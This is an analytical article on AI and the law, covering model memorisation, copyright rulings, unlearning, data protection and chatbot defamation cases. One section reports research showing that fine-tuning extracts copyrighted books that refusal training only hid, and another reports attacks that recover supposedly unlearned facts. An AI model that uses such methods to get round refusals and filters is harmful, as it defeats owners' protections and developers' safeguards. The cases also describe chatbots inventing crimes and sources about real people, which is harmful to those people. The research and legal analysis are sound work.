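|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60.5% | fewer than 2 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
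| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.50 | about 1 in a quadrillion | about a quadrillion |

A long exact match is strong evidence of memorisation because a model that guessed the next token correctly only half the time would almost never reproduce 50 tokens in a row (last row). But the rows above it show that memorisation is a matter of degree. At 0.90, the model has clearly learned something specific about the passage, yet a user who asked once would almost certainly not see it reproduced exactly.

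Cooper and colleagues used this kind of measure in a 2025 study of books and open-weight models. Because the weights are public, a researcher can calculate the probability of a passage directly instead of prompting the model thousands of times. The study gave each model a short stretch of a book, calculated how likely it was to continue with the author's exact words, and repeated this through the whole book. In the paper's first version, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. This threshold is demanding because it requires an average probability of almost 0.99 for each token. A lower threshold would have produced a higher percentage from the same weights, so a figure for how much of a book a model "contains" is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

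The prompt also matters, because a model can continue a book much more easily when researchers supply the preceding text. GEMA's lawyers got the lyrics by giving only a song title and asking for the words, which is closer to what an ordinary user does.

In July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, in a case with less straightforward facts. According to LG München I (2026), GEMA's staff and lawyers entered a song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, and repeated the same prompt up to 176 times for one song. Each prompt produced two recordings. Repetition on that scale affects what a match can prove, because a model with a 1 in 194 chance of producing a given result would produce it at least once in 352 recordings about 84% of the time. GEMA answered that the infringements were consistent and that it had picked the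 clearest example. To test that claim, a court would need to know how many of the recordings resembled the original, and how closely.

### What fine-tuning brings back

A developer can train a model to refuse requests for copyrighted text and can filter its outputs. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) examined whether the text remains in the weights despite these measures. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors. They fine-tuned the models on a creative writing task using other books, then prompted them with plot summaries of excerpts from the test books and collected 100 answers for each excerpt. They measured the share of each book's words that the models reproduced in runs of at least five words, excluding phrases that the summary contained.

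Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of about 7% of a book by this measure, and no run was longer than 26 words. After the researchers fine-tuned the three models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the average for books by other authors was about 49%. For some books the figure reached 85 to 90%, and the longest run exceeded 460 words.

The average can mislead because about 77% of the matching words came from runs of only five to nine words, and only about 6% came from runs longer than 50 words. A model that makes 100 attempts at each excerpt has many chances to match short phrases. Liu and colleagues ran controls with unrelated books and found that the rate expected by chance was well below their results, but few judges would call scattered six-word phrases a copy of a novel. The evidence is much stronger for particular books. With GPT-4o, runs longer than 50 words covered 69%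 of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*.

Two further tests suggest that the models had learned the books in pretraining and that fine-tuning only made them accessible. In the first, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. The second test compared the two versions of Llama 3.1 405B that Meta has published, from before and after the post-training that turns it into an assistant. The earlier version readily reproduced the books and the assistant hardly did. Fine-tuning the assistant brought most of the text back, so its post-training had made the books hard to extract without removing them from the weights.

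A developer that blocks every infringing answer avoids the liability for outputs that the Munich court found in GEMA v. OpenAI. On the court's reasoning, it is still liable for the copy in the weights, because a copy counts even if only someone with full access to the model's parameters could make it perceptible. In the United States, Alsup relied on Anthropic's filters in finding that its training was fair use, and Liu and colleagues argue that their results undermine rulings of that kind. Their argument has some force where a developer lets customers fine-tune its model, though it depends on whether the developer's output filter still applies. Google's filter did still apply, which lowered some of the Gemini scores.

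### Training in one country and deploying in another

Getty's case exposed a gap that lets a company train a model in a country where the law permits it, or where nobody can prove what it did, and offer the finished product somewhere stricter. *Break It Till You Make It* (Yew and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar gap between companies. In its example, one company pretrains a music model on recordings that include Ariana Grande's. A second company fine-tunes it on out-of-copyright melodies, and the product then generates something very close to one of her songs. Both companies appear to have a good defence to a direct infringement claim, because the first can say that it only analysed music and the second that it never used her recordings.

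The Munich ruling seems to close both gaps. If the weights contain the song, the second company copies the song by storing the weights, whatever data it used itself. A model trained in California would likewise carry the copy to a server in Frankfurt, where German law applies. But a court's finding that a model contains a copy would make its developer liable in every country where the model goes only under several conditions, which will often not hold.

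A country's law applies to a copy only if the copy is within its borders. The Munich court could apply German law to OpenAI's weights partly because OpenAI kept its models on servers across Europe, including in Germany, and Hogan Lovells describes the order as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. Suno hosted its website in the United States but stored its model on German servers so that German users got quick responses. A developer could move its servers out of Germany and accept slower responses, which would remove the local copy of the weights but not the claim over outputs, since German users would still receive the lyrics. The Suno order also forbids Suno from making the works available to the public in Germany through its service, so moving the servers might not be enough to comply.

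A developer that publishes its weights has fewer options, since every download to a German computer creates a new copy there. Who is liable for each download is less clear. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the copies in the weights because it provided the models. A company that only downloaded someone else's model might argue that it didn't know what the model contained. That argument could succeed in England, where secondary infringement requires that the defendant knew or had reason to believe it was dealing with an infringing copy. The argument would weaken once a claimant sent the company a list of songs and the prompts that produced them.

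A court also has to decide work by work whether a model contains a copy. GEMA proved its case for nine lyrics and two models, but did not prove that GPT-4o contains the rest of its catalogue. Most books in Cooper and colleagues' tests were not memorised by most of the models. A novelist whose book left no measurable trace in a model would be in Getty's position, able to complain about the training but unable to show a copy within the court's jurisdiction.

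Whether a copy in a model is unlawful depends on each country's law. In *Bartz*, Anthropic won on training even though the court assumed that the weights contained a copy. A German judgment about GPT-4o would be useful evidence in an American court that the lyrics are in the weights, but that court would still have to apply the four fair use factors to decide liability.

The Suno judgment goes further. Besides the copy on German servers, the order forbids Suno to copy the songs in the United States for training. If higher courts uphold it, GEMA could sue in Munich over training abroad without arguing that the weights contain a copy. The EU rule that the court applied in the OpenAI case selects the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. For copying in the United States, that would be American law, including fair use.

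### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice could settle some of this for all member states. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Budapest court referred questions about both training and outputs to the Court of Justice. Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google, reports that the Court of Justice heard the case on 10 March 2026 in its Grand Chamber, a large panel for important cases. The Munich court had declined to refer GEMA's case, saying it had no doubt about how to read EU law.

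An Advocate General gives the court an independent, non-binding opinion, which it often follows. On 3 November, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* not to answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He analysed them anyway in case the judges disagreed, and concluded that training involves acts of reproduction. He also found that applying the text and data mining exception to training neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably prejudices their owners. This is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's view that memorisation can put training outside the exception.

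Szpunar did want the court to rule on the chatbot's answers. Gemini can retrieve current articles from the web to write its answers, so an answer may draw on an article that was never in the training data. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that in Szpunar's view Google could infringe publishers' rights if an answer lets readers skip the article, or if Gemini gets past a paywall to obtain the text. Anyone may still use the facts in an article. When a chatbot retrieves articles this way, the source of the text is easy to identify and the claim has little to do with the weights.

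Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation. If the judges follow Szpunar on which questions to answer, they will decide when a chatbot's use of retrieved articles infringes, and leave the question of whether a model's weights are a copy to the appeal in Munich or to a later reference.

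## Whether later fixes cure unlawful training

A developer that has trained a model on data it had no right to use can retrain the model without that data, but it would have to pay for pretraining twice. A cheaper fix is to add an output filter or try unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data. If such a fix works, the developer may hope that it is no longer responsible for having trained on the data.

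Some engineering papers encourage the hope that later fixes can cure unlawful training. *OBLIVIATE* (2025), which presents an unlearning method, cites an experiment on the Harry Potter books as evidence that unlearning can "reduce legal exposure". *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) rejects the underlying assumption that a repaired model complies with the law if its outputs match those of a model that never learned from the data. The paper calls this assumption output equivalence.

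### The completed-act argument

Utsunomiya and colleagues grant their opponents the best technical case. They assume that the fix works perfectly, so that for every prompt x and answer y:

P*(y | x) = P(y | x; retrained model)

Here P* is the probability that the repaired model gives the answer, and the right-hand side is the same probability for a model retrained from scratch without the unlawful data. They concede this much, so no improvement in unlearning could refute their argument.

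Their main argument is that infringement is complete as soon as someone makes an unlawful copy. Downloading a pirated collection to a server makes one copy, and loading it into a computer's memory for training makes more. Because copyright infringement is subject to strict liability, a filter added later may reduce the developer's penalty but does not undo the infringement.

The claim that later fixes do not cure past unlawful copying is hard to dispute. Anthropic could not erase its liability for pirated books by buying copies later, and Ross Intelligence lost even though its customers never saw a copied headnote.

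The argument also applies beyond copyright. A licence or a website's terms may forbid commercial use or automated copying, even of material that copyright does not protect. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which an American appeals court enforced a consumer-only licence against a man who resold telephone listings. Correcting a model's outputs does not undo a breach of such terms, although a developer may deny that it agreed to them.

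### The contested premise

A completed act creates liability only if it was unlawful, and the argument is weakest on that point. Utsunomiya and colleagues start from the premise that training on copyrighted works without permission infringes copyright. They argue that fair use fails because a generative model competes with the works it learned from. They cite *Bartz*'s ruling on the pirated library but not its ruling that the training itself was fair use. Their argument about competition relies on the 2023 ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which the judge later revised. The Third Circuit's decision supports them much better, though it did not concern generative AI.

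*Bartz* also casts doubt on the idea that the legality of copying is fixed when the copying happens, because Anthropic's filters helped it win on fair use. On this reasoning, a filter helps to show that there was no infringement, rather than curing one. Alsup did not have to decide whether a filter added only after an author had sued would count in the same way.

The premise that training was unlawful is much stronger where the developer obtained the data unlawfully, as Anthropic did with its pirated library, or, in the European Union, ignored an owner's opt-out from text and data mining. A developer in that position can't expect non-infringing outputs to defeat the claim.

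### What the developer keeps

Utsunomiya and colleagues also argue that the weights remain an infringing copy after the fix, because they are a stored file from which a machine can still recover the text. This argument holds when the fix is an output filter, which leaves the weights unchanged. But it fits poorly with their assumption of a perfect fix. If a repaired model answers every prompt exactly as a retrained one would, no prompt can extract more of a book from it than from a model never trained on the book. A claimant would have to find the text in the weights some other way.

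Their last argument is that even if the text is gone, the developer has still saved the price of a licence and reached the market sooner. If the worst it faces is an order to delete the source files after launch, it has a reason to take the data and wait for someone to object. So they want remedies that take away these gains, in some cases by applying to the model itself.

They advise developers to save copies of the weights often during training, so that they can go back to a version from before a contested source was used and train forward without it. This advice partly supports the other side, because going back to an earlier version does not undo the original copying any more than unlearning does, so its value must lie in making the new model lawful to use. A fix can matter a great deal to whether the developer may go on using the model, which is a separate question from whether it owes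 something for the past.

### Unlearning as a way to comply

In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) argue for unlearning as a compliance tool, using the EU's AI Act as their example. They identify six uses: improving accuracy, reducing bias, resisting attacks that extract confidential data, removing the effects of deliberately poisoned data, limiting other harmful outputs, and complying with copyright law. Most of the duties behind these uses concern how a system performs, so a fix that improves its performance can help satisfy them.

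When a duty concerns the data, Marino and colleagues largely agree with the completed-act argument. They assume that removing an opted-out work from a trained model does not cure the breach, because the breach happened when the developer trained on the work. On that assumption, unlearning can help only by preventing further infringement in the model's outputs. They take the same view of the AI Act's data governance rules for high-risk systems, and would like lawmakers or courts to confirm it.

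### How well unlearning works

The usual technical standard compares an unlearned model with one retrained without the data. Training involves chance, so either procedure could produce many slightly different models. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard definition, which requires that for every set R of possible models:

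Pr[retrained model is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model is in R] + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ make the two procedures harder to tell apart, and when both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

A fix that fully meets the definition may still leave in the model what a claimant objects to, because the definition covers only what the model gained from particular examples. Triantafillou and colleagues would call removing this "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept, which means removing the influence of every document that conveys it. A model retrained without a novel might still know the characters from reviews and fan fiction, so a repaired model could match the retrained one perfectly and still produce infringing text.

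With large language models, developers have to rely on approximate unlearning methods, and recent tests suggest that these often hide knowledge without removing it. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a test that reordered the options in multiple-choice questions. When unlearned models got a question wrong in the original order, they got it right in every other order tested 25% of the time, compared with 6% for a retrained model. On a second set of questions, the rates were nearly equal, at 9% and 7%. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that attacks recovered "unlearned" facts, often more easily through indirect questions that require several steps of reasoning. Further training can also bring knowledge back. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resists this better than earlier methods, but not as well as retraining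 does.

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on up to four language models and measured how much each one changed the weights' sensitivity to a given text. On Llama 3.1 8B, three methods, including OBLIVIATE, changed it by less than 0.1% for the hazardous material they were supposed to remove. A fourth, RMU, changed it by about 7% for that material and 6% for related knowledge it was supposed to leave alone. A change in sensitivity does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

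*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compares image classifiers made to forget one class of pictures with classifiers retrained without that class. After unlearning with one method, SCRUB, the classifier never identified the forgotten class correctly, just like a retrained one. But its internal representations of those pictures scored only 0.52 for similarity to those of retrained models, while separately retrained models scored 0.80 against each other. The original classifier, which had forgotten nothing, scored 0.58. These models are small, and a language model might behave differently, but the paper also proves more generally that two classifiers can give identical outputs while differing internally.

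Most tests for copyrighted material in a model's output look for word-for-word repetition. According to *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a model can pass these tests and still reproduce material derived from a work, such as fan fiction.

A developer that relies on unlearning in court would therefore need to show more than that its chatbot no longer answers a direct question. The most convincing comparison is with a model retrained without the data, but the developer was using unlearning to avoid the expense of retraining.

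### Data protection: when unlawful training taints later use

A company that buys a finished model made none of the training copies, so the completed-act argument applies to it only if the weights are themselves a copy. European data protection law deals with such companies more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, sets out three scenarios in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) for what happens when a developer trained a model without a legal basis.

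| Scenario | Effect of the unlawful training on later use |
|---|---|
| The model still contains personal data, and its developer deploys it | Later use may be unlawful, depending on the case |
| The model still contains personal data, and another company deploys it | Later use may be unlawful, and regulators consider what checks that company made |
| The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it | None, if running the model involves no personal data |

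In the first two scenarios, the company deploying the model may rely on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that requires weighing the company's interests against those of the people whose data it uses. In that weighing, regulators should consider the unlawful training and any filters that the developer built in and the purchaser cannot get around. A filter can therefore help the purchaser, but it does not make the training lawful.

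The EDPB expects a purchaser to check for itself where the data came from, for example whether someone leaked it, and whether a regulator or court has found that the training broke the law. Riskier uses call for closer checks. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare that the system complies with data protection law, but a purchaser can't treat that declaration as conclusive.

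The third scenario comes closest to accepting output equivalence, but its test is stricter. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, whether by direct extraction or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and cannot rely on the developer's word alone. Given the experiments on recovering unlearned knowledge, this standard would often be hard to meet with approximate unlearning.

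If a model does meet the standard, the developer remains answerable for the training, but the breach does not make the next user's use of the model unlawful. This answer is more precise than those given by output equivalence or the completed-act argument. National law may be stricter, however. The EDPB points to an Italian rule that nobody may use data processed in breach of data protection law.

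Regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. They may consider the gravity of the breach, the cost of a remedy, and whether retraining would fix the problem. But retraining carries its own privacy risk. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that for some tasks, even perfect retraining could let an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct almost all the training data, including data from people who never asked for deletion.

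### Orders to delete the model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete models. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the FTC's order over Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from unlawfully collected Facebook data.

In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which had used pictures from its photo app, Ever, to develop face recognition. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete, within 90 days, any model built even partly with users' biometric information. It did not allow unlearning or filtering as an alternative. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and later reported that it had deleted the models.

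Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication. Google had earlier paid a fine of $170 million and Facebook one of $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they had developed with unlawfully obtained data. By 2023, CyberScoop had counted five deletion cases, including one against Amazon's Ring.

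Deletion removes the gain that worries Utsunomiya and colleagues, without requiring proof of what the model retains. But the words "in whole or in part" apply however little of the training data was unlawful. Deleting a face recognition model built largely from one app's photos seems reasonable, but the same wording would also require deleting a general-purpose model if a tiny fraction of its training data were unlawful. The EDPB's proportionality test would let a regulator treat these cases differently.

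The Everalbum order binds the company's successors and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with the company. A firm that took over Everalbum would therefore inherit the duty to delete. The order does not mention customers who already had a copy of a model, and it does not require a purchaser to investigate how Everalbum had trained the model.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that recent settlements with Disney and the dating site OkCupid required none. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that people view deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. The agency has also set aside a different kind of order, issued in 2024 against the generative AI company Rytr. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order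 for burdening AI innovation* links the reversal to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

In the OkCupid case, the dating site gave users' photos in 2014 to Clarifai, a face recognition company whose founder had asked for them. Clarifai trained models on the photos, but the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. After some Democrats criticised the settlement as too weak, Clarifai said in April 2026 that it had deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Because Clarifai built its own models, the case does not settle what the buyer of a finished model would owe.

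## False statements about people: Walters, Starbuck and the Munich ruling on Google

Defamation law concerns what a defendant told other people about someone. If a chatbot falsely reports that a named man embezzled money, he can complain about the answer even if the developer had a licence for every training document and those documents contained nothing wrong. The claimants in the copyright cases objected instead to what developers had taken.

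American law also requires proof of fault, and a model can't be careless or malicious. The claimant therefore has to show that people were at fault, usually those who designed the model, tested it or received complaints about it. So a claim about an output can turn into an argument about how the developer built the model.

### What a claimant has to prove

*Defamation in the AI Era*, a memo by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, lists four elements of an American defamation claim: the defendant published a statement to a third party, the statement was a false statement of fact about the claimant, the defendant was at fault, and the claimant's reputation suffered.

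An answer that one user reads in a private chat can count as publication, provided the law treats the company, and not the user who typed the prompt, as the speaker. When a model has invented a crime, the parties seldom dispute that the statement is false.

Fault is the hardest element. Defamation once carried strict liability, but Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, notes that modern American law typically requires at least negligence. Public figures must also show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term has little to do with spite. The Supreme Court created this requirement for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and extended it to other public figures in 1967. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than in most civil claims. If the defendant is a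 company, the claimant must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

Courts developed these rules for newspapers, where one person writes a story and another approves it, but nobody at OpenAI reads a ChatGPT answer before the user does. In its memo, Quinn Emanuel calls it implausible that a language model "knew" its next word was false, so the claimant has to look for fault in the system's design, its warnings, or the company's response to earlier complaints.

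### Accusations with no source

*Battle v. Microsoft* concerns a summary in Microsoft's Bing search engine that combined the true biographies of two men. Jeffery Battle is an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The summary described the educator and then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", which made him appear to be a convicted terrorist. The court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024, so the case may never produce a published ruling on who was responsible.

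Filtering the training data would not have helped Battle, because a developer would want to keep an accurate article about each man. Other accusations have even less basis, because a model can invent a claim outright, as three chatbots did when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation.

Sometimes a model repeats a libel that somebody else published. Even then, the claimant does not need to find the original document, because a person who repeats a libel is generally liable for it too. The claim concerns the model's answer, though proving where the accusation came from might help to show carelessness.

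### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe it

Mark Walters hosts two syndicated American radio programmes about gun rights. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that, after several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. The real complaint contained no such accusation.

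Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. She gave several reasons, each enough to decide the case.

Cason's first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have understood the answer as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could not open the linked complaint and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms of use also warned of inaccurate answers. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

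Eric Goldman, a law professor, points out in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that lawsuits of this kind are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. The ruling does not go that far, because Cason relied on specific warnings in the conversation and on what Riehl himself knew. She did not decide how a case would come out if someone who did not know Walters read the same accusation with only a small-print disclaimer beneath it.

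Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown negligence. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every error its language model made, "no matter the care it took". A newspaper also knows that it will print some mistakes, and that knowledge alone does not make it negligent.

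The comparison with a newspaper is imperfect because an editor can check a story before printing it. But Walters needed to say what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he offered no evidence of this. OpenAI's expert described its efforts to reduce errors as "industry-leading", and Walters called no one to dispute this. Goldman notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it. A claimant with their own expert might therefore do better, and might also persuade a court to ask whether the standard was good enough.

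Walters was also a public figure, at least on this subject, and he could not show that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing that the answer Riehl received would probably be false. He conceded that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not get punitive damages because, as the ABA Journal reports, he had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, welcomed the ruling because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors. But nobody in this case believed the accusation or lost anything because of it, so the ruling is weak evidence of how courts will treat an accusation that did real damage.

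### Starbuck v. Google: 22 statements and an alleged admission

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker from Tennessee, complained to Google repeatedly before he sued. The facts in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) come from his legal complaint, which the Delaware judge had to accept as true when deciding whether to dismiss the case.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google combined Bard with its newer Gemini tool in February 2024. Later that month Starbuck complained publicly again, and the employee wrote to him that she had tried and failed to help and had resigned. He sent written complaints on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and they reached Google's legal department.

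Starbuck sued over 22 statements dated from 14 August 2025, two days after the second letter, to 17 October. Several falsely reported that he had been accused of sexual assault. One accused him of abusing an ex-wife who does not exist, four placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and another claimed that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty. Starbuck alleges that the tools also invented sources for their claims. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

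A Google spokesperson said on the day Starbuck sued that the issues mostly concerned errors in Bard "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). This explanation does not account for the 22 statements, which all date from 2025.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. For the purposes of the motion, it assumed that an AI output can be defamatory. Judge Adams rejected all three arguments on 24 July 2026.

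To show that the statements had been published to other people, Starbuck relied on people who had asked him about accusations they had seen, and on the chatbot's own output, which he alleges said that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that Starbuck was calling the tool unreliable while asking the court to believe its figure. Adams answered that she could dismiss the figure only by inferring that the tool never produced a true statement, and at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour.

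Adams took the same approach to Starbuck's most striking allegation, that the chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whom Google's executives dislike politically. If true, this would be fault in the design of the model and would easily amount to actual malice. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced the admission. No evidence was available yet, and Adams would not rule out that the chatbot could examine its own programming, had found such a bias and had reported it accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but let it proceed.

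The chatbot's supposed admissions are poor evidence. A model generates descriptions of its own design the same way it generates any other text, including invented convictions, so a leading question can produce an invented admission. To count how many users had received a false statement, a chatbot would also need access to records of other people's conversations. Google's engineers and internal documents could settle both points, and Starbuck can now seek that evidence through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant material.

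The letters are a stronger basis for the case. Neither side gave them to the court, so Adams did not know which falsehoods they identified. She held that they might have listed the same accusations and reached the people responsible for Google's AI outputs, and that those people might have done nothing although they could have acted. Google objected that the letters went to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams replied that many people manage such a tool, and that she could not yet rule out that Google's lawyers were among those responsible.

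Google also relied on its disclaimers and on the *Walters* ruling. Adams found no evidence of which warnings had appeared to which users, and would not accept Google's assertion without it. She noted that Cason had ruled after discovery, that Walters had not alleged deliberate defamation, and that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the accusation.

Starbuck has not yet proved anything. To survive a motion to dismiss in Delaware, a claim only needs a possibility of success, a lower threshold than in federal courts, where it has to be plausible. He must still identify people who received the statements and prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. A Georgia judge denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss Walters's case in January 2024, but Walters lost 16 months later.

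### Munich: Google's own statements

On 28 May 2026, the Munich court that had ruled for GEMA decided a case about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays with its search results. The claimants were a publishing house and one of its companies. According to LG München I (2026), a search for the publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche*, German for a scam, produced an overview that began "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview then described the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it.

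It had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it linked to was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

German law distinguishes between someone who directly interferes with another's rights and someone who only contributes to the interference. A search engine that lists other people's pages normally falls into the second group. It only has to act after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web in advance. Google argued that an overview was just another way of displaying search results.

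The court held that Google was directly responsible because the overview used its own words and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it was responsible for what they produced. Treating the overview as a search result would also have left a gap in the publishers' protection, because they could not sue the linked websites for an accusation those sites had never made.

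The reason for sparing search engines did not apply either, because Google could compare its overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. The court added that people can use the internet perfectly well without AI Overviews, but not without search engines.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker can still be liable for a false statement even if the audience could have researched it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without reading the article. The overview made sense on its own, and nothing in it indicated that it might be unreliable. The court also said the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

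The Munich ruling is closer to *Walters* than it looks. Riehl had seen warnings about the very document he was asking about, while a reader of the overview saw a confident "Yes". The larger difference is the remedy. The publishers sought an injunction, which German law grants without proof of fault, so the court did not have to consider what anyone at Google knew or how it had trained the model. Walters and Starbuck sought damages, for which American law requires fault.

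The order forbids Google to repeat most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. By the time of the ruling, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still issued the order because Google had given no binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the accusations again.

Some of the statements counted as opinions, so the court also considered Google's freedom of expression. It gave that freedom little weight because the opinions came from an algorithm rather than from anyone's convictions, and because they rested on false factual claims. An American court might see this differently, as it would have to decide how far the First Amendment protects generated text.

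The order is an interim injunction. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

The Munich court refused Google the protection that European law gives to companies that host other people's content. The American counterpart is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information "provided by another information content provider". A provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, so Google loses Section 230's protection for any overview it is partly responsible for creating.

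A developer could reply that a model only recombines what other people wrote. This argument is most convincing when an answer accurately repeats a defamatory article that someone else published. It is much less convincing when the model invents a crime, because nobody else made the accusation. Similarly, Google lost in Munich partly because no linked page contained the claim.

Quinn Emanuel's memo describes it as unsettled whether Section 230 protects AI-generated content. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the firmer view that it does not, in the Hoover Institution's discussion of the Starbuck case, *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Cason ruled for OpenAI on other grounds, and Google did not invoke Section 230 when it sought to have Starbuck's suit dismissed.

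American courts have generally held that a website keeps its Section 230 protection even after it learns that a user's post is defamatory. If the statute covered generated text in the same way, an AI company would keep its protection even after receiving complaints such as Starbuck's letters.

### Notice and the duty to block

Volokh's main proposal for public figures is usually called notice-and-block. Once someone tells the developer that its model is producing a particular false accusation, the developer must make reasonable efforts to block it. If it does nothing, the people responsible are letting the model repeat an accusation they know is false, which could amount to actual malice. Volokh draws on an older principle, summarised by Dickinson, that a property owner who finds defamatory graffiti on a wall and leaves it there may become responsible for it.

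Quinn Emanuel's memo notes that courts usually judge fault at the moment of publication, so a complaint comes too late to show what the developer knew about the answer that prompted it. But each new answer to a new user is arguably a new publication, and an earlier complaint can show what the developer knew before giving it. The timing of Starbuck's letters would help him on this point if their contents also support him.

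Deciding what the developer has learned from a complaint is harder. Suppose a man complains by letter that a chatbot falsely accused him of assault, and the chatbot then falsely accuses him of a shooting. On a narrow view, nobody at the company knew that the second accusation was false, but on a broader view, it is reckless to let a model keep answering questions about a man after learning that it keeps inventing crimes for him. Starbuck's complaints about Bard help him only on the broader view. Adams did not choose between the two views, though she noted that Google had combined Bard with Gemini and that the two products might share a design.

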